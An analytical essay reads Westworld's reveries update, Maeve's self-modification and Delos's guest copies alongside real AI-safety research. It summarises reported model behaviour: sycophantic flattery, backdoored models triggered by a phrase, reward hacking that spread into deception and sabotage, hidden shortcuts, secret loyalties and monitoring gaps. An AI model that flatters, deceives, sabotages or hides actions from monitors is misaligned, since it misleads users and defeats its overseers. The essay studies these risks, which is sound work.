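A host may stray from its loop by chance, but the first season's failures begin with a software update. Theresa Cullen worries whenever Bernard's team releases one. When he reminds her that the park hasn't had a critical failure in over thirty years, she concludes, according to TVmaze, that one must be overdue. A long period without a failure doesn't by itself make one more likely, but she soon turns out to be right.

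### From a new gesture to a recall

Bernard notices the change before anything goes wrong. He and Elsie are observing Clementine, the saloon host, when she makes a small finger movement that isn't in her standard set. Bernard explains that Ford has slipped a new class of gestures, the reveries, into the latest update. He admires them because such tiny details make guests fall in love with the hosts. About 200 hosts, a tenth of the population, have the update by then.

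The first host to visibly malfunction is Sheriff Pickett, who is leading two guests on a manhunt when a fly lands on his cheek. He starts repeating himself and seizes up as if he were having a stroke. Theresa asks whether the update is to blame, and Bernard won't rule it out. She wants to recall every updated host and roll the software back to the previous version. Sizemore protests that this would wreck his storylines, and Bernard wants to finish his diagnostics first. Theresa gives way, on condition that Bernard reports any further odd behaviour at once.

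That night the bandit Walter shoots his partner Rebus and at least six other hosts. Elsie says the two should turn on each other only if a guest takes them on a particular storyline, and that Walter always loses. Bernard now accepts that the update is the cause, but points out that Walter kills hosts all the time and did not hurt any guests. He proposes rolling back the updated hosts, cleaning them up and returning them to service. Theresa overrules him and orders Stubbs to pull in all the updated hosts, examine them and decommission any that are faulty.

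Bernard judges the incident by the harm it did, while Theresa judges it by how far Walter went beyond what his script allows. Theresa's test is better for deciding when to act, because by the time a guest is hurt, the ban on harming people has already failed and the park has little else to protect guests.

Fandom notes that Bernard has told nobody that the suspect part of the update was Ford's unofficial addition, so Theresa thinks the mistake was Bernard's own. She sends him to tell Ford, who is amused. Ford teases Bernard for being too embarrassed to name the culprit, remarks that evolution works through mistakes, and asks Bernard to indulge him in an occasional mistake.

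The staff collect the updated hosts under cover of Hector's robbery, and most of them pass their checks. Peter Abernathy, who has been staring at his photograph since the evening before, fails. Ford has him load his previous configuration, and for a few sentences he speaks as the kindly rancher again. Then he becomes frightened and says he must warn Dolores about the things people do to her. Back in his current build, he quotes Shakespeare and Gertrude Stein, threatens Ford and Bernard with revenge, and grabs Ford.

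Nobody programmed Peter to behave this way. Ford recognises the Professor, a cult leader Peter once played in a horror storyline called "The Dinner Party", and Bernard concludes that the reveries let Peter access fragments of his old roles. Ford calls it "our old work coming back to haunt us" and sees no cause for alarm.

Technicians drill into Peter's head, and staff put him and Walter in cold storage. Dolores passes her interview with Stubbs, but the programmer beside him fears that the shock of Peter's breakdown has affected Dolores's core code. Stubbs dismisses the concern, saying that Dolores has had so many repairs that she is practically new. As Dolores tells him what her father, Peter, whispered, a brief flashback shows Peter still whispering, so she may have left something out.

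Teddy, another host, shows a small sign of memory the next morning when he wakes on his train and rubs the spot where a bandit's bullet killed him. In notes comparing the episode's repeated days, Smythe points out that Teddy seemed fine after the Man in Black shot him earlier. One gesture is weak evidence, but the recall was supposed to find this kind of behavior.

### Why the memories were still there

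Delos's memory wipe seems to leave a host's old memories in place, much as many computers delete a file by only marking its space as free. Recovery software can often restore such a file until new data overwrites it. The leftover memories did no obvious harm as long as the host's software had no way to look them up.

Ford's update gives hosts gestures that are each tied to a specific memory, so the software has to reach that memory to produce the movement. Bernard compares the result to a subconscious. Clementine moves her finger. Walter recalls enough of his past to pick out hosts that once killed him, and Peter regains the speech and temper of a character he hasn't played for over ten years. The series never explains in technical terms how memory access built for gestures came to bring back so much.

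Rolling back the update removes the hosts' access to their old memories but not the memories themselves, which a later change could expose again. It also doesn't erase what the hosts learned while they had access. Peter had already spoken to Dolores, and removing the update from him would not make her forget what he said. To be safe, the staff would have had to overwrite the old memories in every host, including those that had never received the update.

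### What a limited release can catch

Software companies often send an update to a small share of machines first, so that engineers can catch a fault before it spreads. The series doesn't say whether Delos stopped at 10% of hosts on purpose, but stopping there limited the damage in the same way. Three of the 200 updated hosts, Pickett, Walter and Peter, visibly failed, a rate of 1.5%. At that rate, updating all 2,000 hosts would have produced about 30 failures.

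Whether such a release reveals a fault depends partly on luck. Suppose the fault appears in 1% of updated hosts, independently of one another. Each host then has a 99% chance of being free of it, and the chance that all 200 are free of it is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.134.

About 13% of the time, the staff would find nothing wrong, however good their checks. They would then update the remaining 1,800 hosts and should expect about 18 of them to be faulty. The first group would need 299 hosts to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty host. If the fault affected one host in 1,000, a group of 200 would miss it about 82% of the time.

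These figures hold only if the diagnostic always recognises a faulty host. If it recognises only half of faulty hosts, each host has a 0.5% chance of being both faulty and caught, and the chance of finding nothing rises to 0.995^200, or about 37%. If the diagnostic can't detect the fault at all, as with a host that remembers but answers "no" to every question, the chance of finding nothing is 100%, whether staff check 200 hosts or 2,000.

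Some faults also need a trigger. Peter broke down after finding a photograph of William's fiancée. The finale reveals that William dropped it at the ranch some thirty years earlier, as The Mary Sue's *Westworld's Season 1 Finale* recounts. Peter might have passed every check the day before he found it.

A limited release also keeps a fault from spreading only if the updated machines can't affect the others. Delos returned its updated hosts to a park where all the hosts talk to one another all day.

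### The Clementine demonstration

The update comes up again in the seventh episode, where it is used in an office dispute. Charlotte Hale tells Theresa that the board wants Ford to retire but fears he will destroy 35 years of research data when he leaves. The data exist only inside the park. Before the rest of the board arrives, Hale wants to secure the data and show how dangerous Ford's creations can be.

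Theresa presents a rigged test in which Clementine appears to remember a beating that staff have just wiped from her memory, and batters her attacker. According to the *Trompe L'Oeil* episode article on Fandom's Westworld Wiki, the attacker is a host that staff have coded so that other hosts take it for a human. The test is meant to suggest that Clementine would do the same to a guest. It also shows that Theresa's department can change what a host recognises as human, a weakness Ford exploits in reverse before the massacre.

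Theresa then claims that memories the wipe missed overloaded the hosts' decision-making until they could override their primary rules and act on grudges. She accuses Bernard of either not having written the code or having become careless with guests' lives. Hale asks him whether anyone else was responsible. He doesn't name Ford, Ford says nothing, and Hale fires Bernard. The reviewer for Mind Matters can't see what the two women gain by this. Most likely, they wanted Bernard to implicate Ford and settled for firing Bernard when he didn't.

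Recaps differ on what the test compared. According to Westworld Wiki, Clementine ran the new software in both rounds, with a memory wipe in between. According to The Mary Sue's *Long-Suspected Secrets Got Revealed In Westworld's “Trompe L'Oeil”*, she ran her old software in the first round and Ford's update in the second. Neither design would have been convincing even if nobody had tampered with Clementine. If she ran the update in both rounds, the test didn't show how a host without it would behave after a beating and a wipe. If she got the update between rounds, the test couldn't separate its effects from those of the first beating. A fair test would put two hosts, one with the update and one without, through the same two rounds.

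Bernard tells Theresa afterwards that he found glaring signs of human tampering in Clementine's code, and that Ford must have seen through the test too. To her surprise, he still agrees with its conclusion. Arnold wrote half of the park's original code, nobody fully understands how the hosts work, and Bernard has come to think something is wrong with them. He believes hosts depart from their scripts by drawing on memories of earlier rounds, and that after countless repetitions they are close to "some kind of change".

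Theresa has faked evidence of a real danger. If anyone had exposed the fraud, the board would have had a good excuse to ignore the warning as well. Nobody has the chance to expose it, because Bernard leads her to the hidden laboratory and kills her before she can act on what he has told her.

### A bug, a buried ability, sabotage or a plan

At first the staff treat the failures as an unintended defect in the new code. This fits Ford's talk of mistakes and the timing, since the trouble followed the update. If such a defect were the only problem, a rollback would be a sensible fix. By the seventh episode, Theresa's team says it has rolled back every host except Clementine. Yet Maeve still remembers her past, so either the rollback failed or the update was never the only cause.

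Bernard later theorizes that the update exposed an ability the hosts already had. The Julian Jaynes Society's *Westworld & The Bicameral Mind* (2016), an essay by followers of the psychologist whose theory of consciousness the series borrows, quotes Bernard as saying, "Out of repetition comes variation". Peter is good evidence for Bernard's theory because everything he recites belonged to an earlier role. The theory also explains why removing the update might not be enough.

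Sabotage is also a reasonable suspicion. As Walter kills the other hosts, he shouts to Arnold that he won't die this time. Before the finale, the Julian Jaynes Society wondered whether Ford had really inserted the reveries. In the finale, Bernard tells Ford that Arnold is behind the changes and is still fighting him. Arnold has been dead for about 35 years, so he could only be doing so through code he left behind. There was a saboteur of sorts in the building, but the staff's search led them to the wrong person, Theresa. Elsie traced the stray woodcutter to Theresa's scheme for smuggling data out of the park, a real security breach that had nothing to do with the reveries.

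After the finale, by far the best explanation is that Ford acted deliberately. He rejects Bernard's theory about Arnold. According to Showbiz Junkies' summary, he says that suffering led the hosts to awaken, that he understood this only after Arnold's death, and that he now knows how to save Bernard. He then gives his farewell speech at a gala where he has arranged for the hosts to attack. VODzilla.co's *UK TV review* concludes that Ford used Arnold's old reveries code to wake Dolores. That would explain why some recaps credit Arnold with the reveries and others credit Ford, since Arnold could have had the idea and Ford could have released it.

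Ford's intention is compatible with Bernard's theory, which explains how the update worked, while the finale explains why Ford released it. It weakens the bug theory, because the memories were returning as Ford wished. Ford's calm over Peter also looks different in hindsight, though in the first episode it could pass for an old man being too vain to admit to sloppy work.

This doesn't mean Ford planned each failure. Smythe, revisiting the first episode after the season ended, infers that Ford's mistakes are a deliberate attempt to make the hosts evolve, and thinks Peter finds the half-buried photograph almost as if someone had programmed him to. The first inference fits the finale well. The second is possible, but Ford could want the hosts to remember without knowing which of them would break down first, or over what. Unlike the staff, who were surprised that the hosts changed at all, he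 can only have been surprised by the details.

Each explanation calls for a different response. For a bug, the staff would need to roll back the update. For a buried ability, they would need to deal with the memories in all 2,000 hosts. To stop a saboteur, they would have to find out who had access, and if Ford was responsible, someone would have to take away his power to change the software. Theresa's recall suited a bug. The investigators might still have learned more from it if they had been independent, but Ford himself questioned Peter, identified the host's old role and told everyone not to worry.

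### Three real cases

AI companies also find unexpected behaviour after updating their systems. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained publicly within days. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

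OpenAI explained its error in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because the measured results were good. It later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

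This is the closest match to what Theresa and Bernard thought they were dealing with. Much like OpenAI's testers, the programmer who doubted Dolores was uneasy about something the checklist didn't cover. OpenAI's small trial also failed in the way the worked example predicts. It measured whether users liked the answers, so adding more users would not have helped. OpenAI's rollback was more effective than Delos's, because the restored GPT-4o retained nothing from the update's three days in service, while a rolled-back host keeps its memories.

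The second case is an experiment from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the answers did not mention. They asked it questions unrelated to code, and on a selected set of these it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone wasn't responsible. The researchers found the effect by accident and published it as a warning.

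Later work suggests why such a narrow change had such broad effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity linked to villainous characters in the model's initial training text. Training on bad answers strengthened this pattern, and training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This resembles Bernard's theory of a buried ability, since a small change brought out something already present. The likeness to the hosts' revolt is superficial, though, because Walter remembers the hosts that killed him, while the model had no such history and was reproducing a kind of character from its training text.

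Betley and colleagues also built a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. Someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have passed it, much as Delos might have passed Peter the day before he found the photograph.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a related problem without planting a phrase. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and also began to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. Ordinary safety training on chat-like exchanges made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The interview with Dolores has the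 same gap, because it tests how she talks to staff and not how she acts in the park.

On 13 October 2026, Google described a training accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, its account of safety work on the model. It had mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which might have looked like progress, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Only comparing what the model did with what it wrote could reveal this rise. Google cites the accident as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

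The reveries update and Google's penalty were both hidden changes that altered a system's behaviour, but Ford's update brought hidden memories into the open, while the penalty hid something that had been visible. The recall is a better comparison for the penalty. Technicians drill into Peter's head after he says aloud what he remembers, while Stubbs sends Dolores home after she keeps quiet. Delos selects only once, among different hosts, whereas training repeatedly adjusts the same model. Even so, if a company keeps removing the hosts that talk, then regardless of what the remaining hosts remember, they will be ones that keep quiet.

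## Hidden instructions and self-editing: Arnold, Ford and Maeve

The reveries update changed 200 hosts at once, so the staff could notice a pattern. A change to a single host is easier to miss, particularly if the person who makes it also controls who can inspect the host. Arnold and Ford both use such changes to cause a killing. Maeve, a host, gains similar powers by pressuring two repair technicians.

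### Arnold gives Dolores a second personality

According to Digital Trends, Arnold could not convince Ford that the hosts were conscious, so he decided to cause a disaster that would stop the park from opening. He merged Dolores's personality with that of Wyatt, a violent character. With Teddy's help, Dolores shot the other hosts, then Arnold and herself. Teddy's memories of a massacre by his old enemy Wyatt are a distorted version of that day.

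The series never shows Arnold needing anyone's approval for the merger. If the system had required a second person to approve it, that person would probably have been Ford, who had good reason to refuse because he disagreed with Arnold about the hosts and wanted the park to open.

Even a change log that Arnold couldn't edit would not have stopped him. Logs deter people who fear discovery, but Arnold wanted the killings to cause a scandal and planned to be dead by then. A log might still have helped Bernard and Theresa by giving them a reason to look for similar edits.

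Ford dies in much the same way as Arnold. In the finale he leaves Dolores the gun that killed Arnold and tells her that what she does next is up to her. He also creates the occasion for his death, but the series doesn't show him giving her an order.

### Ford's unlisted hosts and Bernard

Ford also keeps hosts that don't appear on the park's register. In the sixth episode, Bernard consults an old tracking system and finds several of them in a remote sector. They are copies of Ford's childhood family that Arnold built for him and that Ford secretly maintains. Theresa's department can recall or inspect only the hosts it knows about, so it never checks the unlisted ones. Delos could have prevented this fairly easily by counting its hosts with a system that Ford didn't run.

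The hidden laboratory where Bernard kills Theresa is in the same house. According to Criminal Element's review of the episode, Ford had programmed Bernard to do whatever he wanted, including having the affair with Theresa. Ford orders the murder on screen, but the affair may have been Bernard's own doing.

In the next episode, Ford adjusts Bernard's settings to calm him, has him destroy the evidence of the affair, and wipes his memory of it. Bernard also remembers attacking Elsie, who had been tracing unauthorised changes to old hosts. She is alive in season two, though Digital Trends had taken the flashback as confirmation that he had killed her.

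Ford overlooks Stubbs's memory of the affair, and Stubbs is disturbed that Bernard behaves as if it never happened. A log that the culprit can't edit is useful because it likewise keeps a copy of the facts out of his reach. But Stubbs's memory was less safe than it seemed, since he is also a host, as season three confirms.

Bernard was supposed to check Ford's work, but a second reviewer helps only if he is independent. Suppose two reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten. If they work independently, both will miss a harmful change only once in a hundred. If the person making the change controls both reviewers in one case in twenty, the chance that it gets through rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, nearly six times as high. Ford controlled Bernard all the time, so Bernard's review provided no check on Ford's work.

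In the ninth episode, Bernard reprograms Clementine, gives her a gun and uses her to force Ford to return his memories. But she can't keep Ford in check, because he has a back door into her mind and Bernard's. He uses it to stop her and make Bernard shoot himself.

### Maeve has herself rewritten

Maeve starts with far less access than either founder. Mind Matters explains that once she can wake at will during repairs, she regularly visits Felix, the technician who tells her that she is a machine. His colleague Sylvester catches them and threatens to report him. David Cranmer's review of the sixth episode describes Maeve stepping in with a scalpel and telling Sylvester that she knows all about him. Sylvester gives in, logs in to the software that controls her attribute matrix, and hands Felix the tablet.

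Maeve gets the technicians to turn down her loyalty and her sensitivity to pain, and then to turn up her "bulk apperception", the series' term for general intelligence, to the maximum. She was already cleverer than most hosts because her role involves running a business. Each change helps her get the next one, because being less loyal gives her less reason to obey the technicians, feeling less pain gives her less to fear from them, and being more intelligent makes her better at manipulating them.

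Two episodes later, Sylvester plans to put Maeve in the incinerator while she is switched off, but Felix secretly leaves her awake. He has also removed the code that stops her from harming humans, and she slashes Sylvester's throat, then makes Felix seal the wound. Felix has given her command of other hosts too, and she tests it during Hector's raid on the town by making the lawmen shoot one another. Security doesn't notice that she no longer obeys its commands until she kills the new Clementine.

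The presence of two technicians made little difference, because Maeve had won over one and threatened the other. A reviewer she had never met would have been harder to pressure, but the simplest protection would have been to limit what the technicians' accounts could do. Someone who repairs bodies doesn't need to set a host's intelligence to the maximum, delete the ban on harming people or give one host authority over the rest. If Sylvester's login had not allowed these changes, Maeve could not have forced him to make them.

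### The escape plan in her code

The technicians working on Maeve's settings discover that someone has already altered them. In the finale, Sylvester tells Maeve that the earlier changes let her wake herself. She finds Bernard in storage, has Felix repair him, and asks him who made the changes. According to the fan site Fetchland, the changes appear under the name "Arnold".

The park therefore had some record of changes, but it showed only which account was used, and someone else could use Arnold's account after his death. Ford is by far the most likely culprit. The record would have been useful as evidence only if it had tied each change to a living person, and Delos should have closed Arnold's account when he died.

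Bernard then tells Maeve that her escape is a storyline. The tablet lists steps she has already taken, such as recruiting allies, and steps still to come. She refuses to believe him, breaks the tablet and carries on. The discovery also shows the limits of tighter rules for technicians, which would have stopped Maeve from obtaining new powers through Felix but would not have stopped Ford from giving them to her himself.

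Felix gives Maeve a piece of paper with her daughter's location in the park. She boards the train, watches a mother and her little girl, and gets off just before the power goes out.

There is good evidence that Maeve departs from her script when she leaves the train. One instruction on Bernard's tablet is to infiltrate the mainland, and she doesn't go there. Nolan and Joy also said on a podcast, quoted in Kotaku Australia's *Westworld Creators Reveal What Maeve Was Thinking*, that leaving the train was "the first real decision" she had made all season. Nolan added that the series films hosts with a smooth-moving Steadicam when they follow their programming and switches to a handheld camera when they improvise. Ford supports this reading in season two, when he admits to Maeve that he was wrong to try to force her to escape.

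Some viewers were not convinced. One commenter on the Kotaku Australia article objected that showrunners always mislead viewers about questions like this. Bernard also never finishes reading the code, so a later line could have told Maeve to turn back. Her love for her daughter began as programming too, and when she asks Bernard to delete her memories of her daughter, he says he can't do it without destroying Maeve. Perhaps that earlier programming led her to disobey the recent script.

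Another commenter answered this last objection by arguing that although Delos wrote the relationship, Maeve really did spend time looking after the girl, and she acts on her memories of it. This explains how she could surprise the person who wrote her instructions, because they didn't include what she did with those memories, but it doesn't show that her choice was free of programming.

Whether Maeve departs from the script depends largely on what counts as the script. If it is only the escape plan, she almost certainly does, because she gets off the train instead of following one of the plan's main instructions, to go to the mainland. She can't depart from a script that includes everything Delos ever put into her, just as a person can't make a decision without using their upbringing. The narrower meaning matters more for control, because Maeve acts against Ford's wishes even though he had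 complete access to her code.

### The hosts' network

In season one, Maeve commands other hosts by speaking. In season two, she learns to do it silently, through a network that connects the hosts. Delos staff capture her, discover the ability and copy it into Clementine, whom they use to make hosts kill each other. Delos didn't have to invent this weapon, because whoever captured Maeve could copy her authority over other hosts.

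The network also made it unsafe to treat the hosts as separate machines. In a real parallel, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

### Secret loyalties in AI systems

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger of a real insider like Ford in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, people who seized power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a leader may no longer need them. The report warns of systems built to obey one leader, of a few people having sole access to powerful capabilities, and of "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve everyone but really serves one person. Ford's revolt fits the argument well because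 he carries it out without human accomplices.

The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. Bernard fits this definition closely, with Ford as the principal. He is an extreme case because he doesn't know about his loyalty either.

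*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, distinguishes loyalties by how often they operate and how much the system decides for itself. Bernard kills Theresa on a direct order, so that part of his loyalty is narrow in both respects. Maeve's escape plan is broader because it runs for several episodes, gives her goals such as finding allies, and leaves her to work out how to win them over.

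Evidence from real models is still limited. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, nobody planted a loyalty, but the case shows that a released model can favour one person's views without its users being told. The summary also describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately gave small models narrow loyalties. Auditors who questioned the models directly never uncovered the loyalties, even when they knew roughly what to look for. Questioning Bernard would also have failed, because he would have sincerely denied everything.

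Banerjee is more hopeful in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026). He argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, where a model develops goals nobody intended. A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, and the list of plausible ones is short. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, or 500 to 2,000 including every insider with access to training systems, and auditors could test a model for loyalty to each. Catching the culprit also removes the source of the problem, while a misaligned model's successors may be equally misaligned.

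Delos's board already distrusted Ford, so it could have had outsiders test how hosts behaved when his interests conflicted with the company's. Removing him would have been harder, because he controlled the research data.

Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, since the same person is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. Bernard couldn't do this when he armed Clementine, because every host came from the same workshop. Banerjee thinks one AI company will probably pull far ahead of the others, in which case no other company would have models good enough to check its own.

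More broadly, he wants to deter people by making a loyalty so difficult to plant, and the punishment so severe, that a rational person won't try. This should work on an executive who wants to enjoy the power he gains, but it would have done little to deter Arnold or Ford, who both arranged their own deaths.

### Checks that also bind the people in charge

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that AI companies require several people to approve the release of a model or a change to its training data. They also recommend logs that nobody can alter and an independent check that the released model is the one the company approved. These measures would address most of what goes wrong at Delos, but companies hesitate to adopt them partly because they slow down work.

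Senior executives are particularly difficult to guard against because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Ford does all of this. The secret loyalties agenda therefore calls for access rules that apply to executives as well. Junior engineers pose a different risk, since they work directly on the models and attract less attention. Felix and Sylvester are in much the same position, and nobody at Delos pays attention to what they do at night.

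Review by a second person is also becoming rarer at AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents increasingly checking the work of other agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million records, of which people read about 50, or at most about one in a million.

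This fraction doesn't show how much harmful behaviour the monitors miss, because people read records the monitors flagged as suspicious. A good filter could make those 50 very informative. But if the monitors share a fault with the agents they watch, the relevant records may never reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a misaligned agent inside a company could influence how its successors are trained and tested. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they increasingly rely on evaluations that AI agents help run.

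## Delos's guest records and the claim that people are simple code

Delos keeps copies of its guests as well as its hosts. It secretly records park visitors for decades, and season two reveals that it has been trying to turn the recordings into working replicas. The AI that runs the project concludes that humans are short, predictable programs that cannot change. Researchers have tested parts of that conclusion on real people.

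### How Delos copies a guest

According to Westworld Wiki, the plan to record guests begins when William pitches it to his father-in-law, James Delos, the company's founder, saying that a good businessman would see the value of data on the guests. James later falls terminally ill, and the company tries to keep him alive by putting his mind into a host.

To copy a guest, Delos first has to record them. In the ninth episode of season two, as described in Westworld Wiki's *Vanishing Point*, William tells his daughter Emily, "At first we weren't sure what we'd need. So we recorded everything." When Emily doubts that this could work without a picture of what went on in the guests' heads, William points to his hat. The hats Delos gave its guests contained scanners that imaged their minds throughout their stay.

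The hosts also collect data. Rolling Stone's *‘Westworld’ Season Premiere Recap* describes faceless "drone" hosts in a secret outpost extracting recordings of guests, and guests' DNA, from the park's androids. Delos also records its own employees and, according to The Daily Dot, soldiers who train in one of its parks.

The hat distantly resembles functional magnetic resonance imaging, a real technology that maps brain activity. The psychologist Mara Mather told Sloat, in *'Westworld' Season 2*, that the idea was "not implausible". She said that with enough training data from one person, researchers can already extract a blurry image of what that person is seeing or imagining, and that the machinery may one day fit into a hat. But a record of what someone sees doesn't contain the rules they use to decide how to respond, so Delos has to work those out.

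The Forge is the archive that holds Delos's records of four million guests. Its control system fits a program to each person, runs it through simulated scenes from that person's visit, and compares the program's decisions with the recording. The series calls the closeness of the match "fidelity". If the match is close, Delos can put the program into a host body, where someone who knew the original person interviews it.

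Opening the archive requires an encryption key. Lisa Joy told Hooton (2018), in *Westworld season 2 episode 10*, that there was only one, which Delos had added to the code in Peter Abernathy's control unit. This is why Charlotte Hale tries so hard to smuggle Abernathy, the malfunctioning host who was once Dolores's father, out of the park. A single key is easy to keep secret, but anyone who captures Abernathy can get every guest's file. Dolores takes his control unit and carries it into the Forge.

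Reading the two seasons together, Faucheux (2021) argues in *Westworld, Seasons 2-3* that the parks collect data to control the population. On screen, however, Delos's aims are profit and immortality, and Serac already controls the population in season three while still looking for the guest records.

### The 149 copies of James Delos

James is the first person Delos tries to bring back. In the fourth episode of season two, he exercises in a comfortable apartment, makes coffee and meets William, who has come for a "baseline" interview. James asks whether they are supposed to have exactly the same conversation later, which seems far-fetched to him.

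Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 2* describes William's later visits to James. The two have almost the same conversation as before, and William hands James a sheet of paper with every word of it already written down. James realises that he is a copy and that the original died about seven years ago, and he begins to break down. By the third visit William is an old man, and he is talking to the 149th copy of James, which has lasted 35 days. William tells him that the engineers call the problem a "cognitive plateau", in which a copy is stable for hours or days before its mind rejects reality.

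Staff burned the first 148 copies after they failed. William, who has decided that people aren't meant to live forever, leaves the last one to decay under observation. Bernard and Elsie later find it in a wrecked room with a dead technician, and Elsie burns it.

The interview is a weak test, because a copy can pass by repeating its lines. Den of Geek compares James to an actor learning a part, and notes that by the third visit he has started changing the wording slightly. He breaks down when William tells him something that wasn't in the original conversation, such as that he will never leave. Ford later gives Bernard another explanation, that a human mind works well in a simulation but degrades in a host body. The engineers could have told the two explanations apart by giving a simulated James the same bad news, but the series never shows them trying this.

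Bernard also began as a copy, in his case of Arnold. In the season finale, Dolores interviews a host version of Arnold and finds him almost identical to the man she remembers, though she notes that small differences grow into major deviations over time. According to Cinema St. Louis, she puts him through more than 11,000 trials. She eventually makes him different on purpose, and he becomes Bernard, because the real Arnold wanted to die.

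### A man in 10,247 lines

When Dolores and Bernard enter the Forge, its control system appears to them as James's dead son, Logan. According to Westworld Wiki, it tells them that it created 18 million versions of James before one reproduced his decisions in the park. It searched for the reasons behind those decisions and came to believe that people don't really make decisions. The earlier versions had failed because they were too complicated. It shows Dolores and Bernard a thin book that contains James's entire code.

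Rappler gives the book's length as 10,247 lines, Westworld Wiki rounds this to 10,000, and Cinema St. Louis gives about 15,000. Rappler's figure is right, since it comes from the speech itself, which describes a human as "just a brief algorithm". Giacaglia quotes the speech as an epigraph in *Making Things Think*, a book about AI.

At 40 characters a line, 10,247 lines come to 409,880 characters (about 0.4 megabytes), the length of a 70,000-word novel. At that size, the books of all four million guests would take up about 1.6 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

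The 18 million attempts raise the possibility that the match was luck. If the system had generated copies at random and judged them on 24 yes-or-no decisions, each copy would have had a 1 in 2^24 chance, or about 1 in 17 million, of getting all 24 right, so about one perfect match would be expected. Luck can't explain a match on hundreds of decisions, and James must have made at least that many in the park. Still, the usual safeguard is to keep some scenes back and test the chosen copy on those, and the finale doesn't mention any such test.

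The remark about complicated copies makes statistical sense. A model with too many adjustable parts can overfit, meaning that it reproduces every accident in the data it was fitted to and then does badly on anything new. But a simple model can be the best available forecast of a person without being a complete account of them, just as "much like yesterday" is often a decent weather forecast.

### Short, predictable and unable to change

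The control system conflates three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the rules behind a person's behaviour are short, that anyone who knows the rules can predict the behaviour, and that people cannot change.

A one-line rule is enough to separate shortness from predictability. Take a number x between 0 and 1, calculate 4x(1 − x), and do the same with the result. Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. Mathematicians call the rule the logistic map. It contains no randomness, but a small error in the starting number doubles at each step on average. After 33 steps, an error of one in ten billion has grown to about

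2^33 ÷ 10^10 ≈ 0.86,

which is nearly as large as an error can be when every value lies between 0 and 1. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely buys only about ten more steps. Dolores's remark about small differences describes the same effect.

From almost any starting point, the values of the logistic map average 0.5 in the long run, and about 20% of them fall below 0.1. Someone who can't predict the fortieth value can therefore still describe the distribution of the next million values very well.

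The example shows only that the thinness of James's book is no evidence that his behaviour is easy to forecast. It doesn't show that people are chaotic. Many people eat the same breakfast every day, and a small error about such a person doesn't grow.

A fixed program also doesn't rule out change. A chess program that learns from its games may run the same few thousand lines of code but play very differently after a month. The control system offers a single memory as proof. Logan, addicted to drugs, begs his father, James, for help one last time. James turns him away, and Logan dies of an overdose some months later. The system says that every version of James it made ended up at this moment.

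That is much less impressive than it sounds. The system's task was to find copies that did what James had done, so a copy that took Logan in would have counted as an error. To test whether James could have acted differently, the system would have had to change the circumstances, for example by letting Logan come back sober. The real James also felt guilty about the decision for the rest of his life, and might well have chosen differently given another chance.

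Cinema St. Louis also objects that nobody has run the same trials on hosts, so Dolores has no grounds for thinking hosts are freer than people. Lee Sizemore, the vain head of narrative, changes in the same episode that presents the verdict that people can't. He dies holding off a security team so that Maeve can escape. A believer in the verdict could answer that Sizemore was always going to do this, but then no behaviour could count as evidence against the verdict.

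Jonathan Nolan treated the idea as more than a plot device. At a screening reported by Mellor (2018), he said the writers had started from the proposition that humans lack free will, which seemed like a science fiction conceit until they read about the experiments. He described brain scans that reveal which of two buttons people will press before they consciously choose. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) reports a well-known experiment of this kind. The researchers could predict which button a person would press several seconds ahead, but they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result falls far short of showing that a person's life can be predicted, and the experiment did not test whether people change over the years.

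### Forecasting real lives

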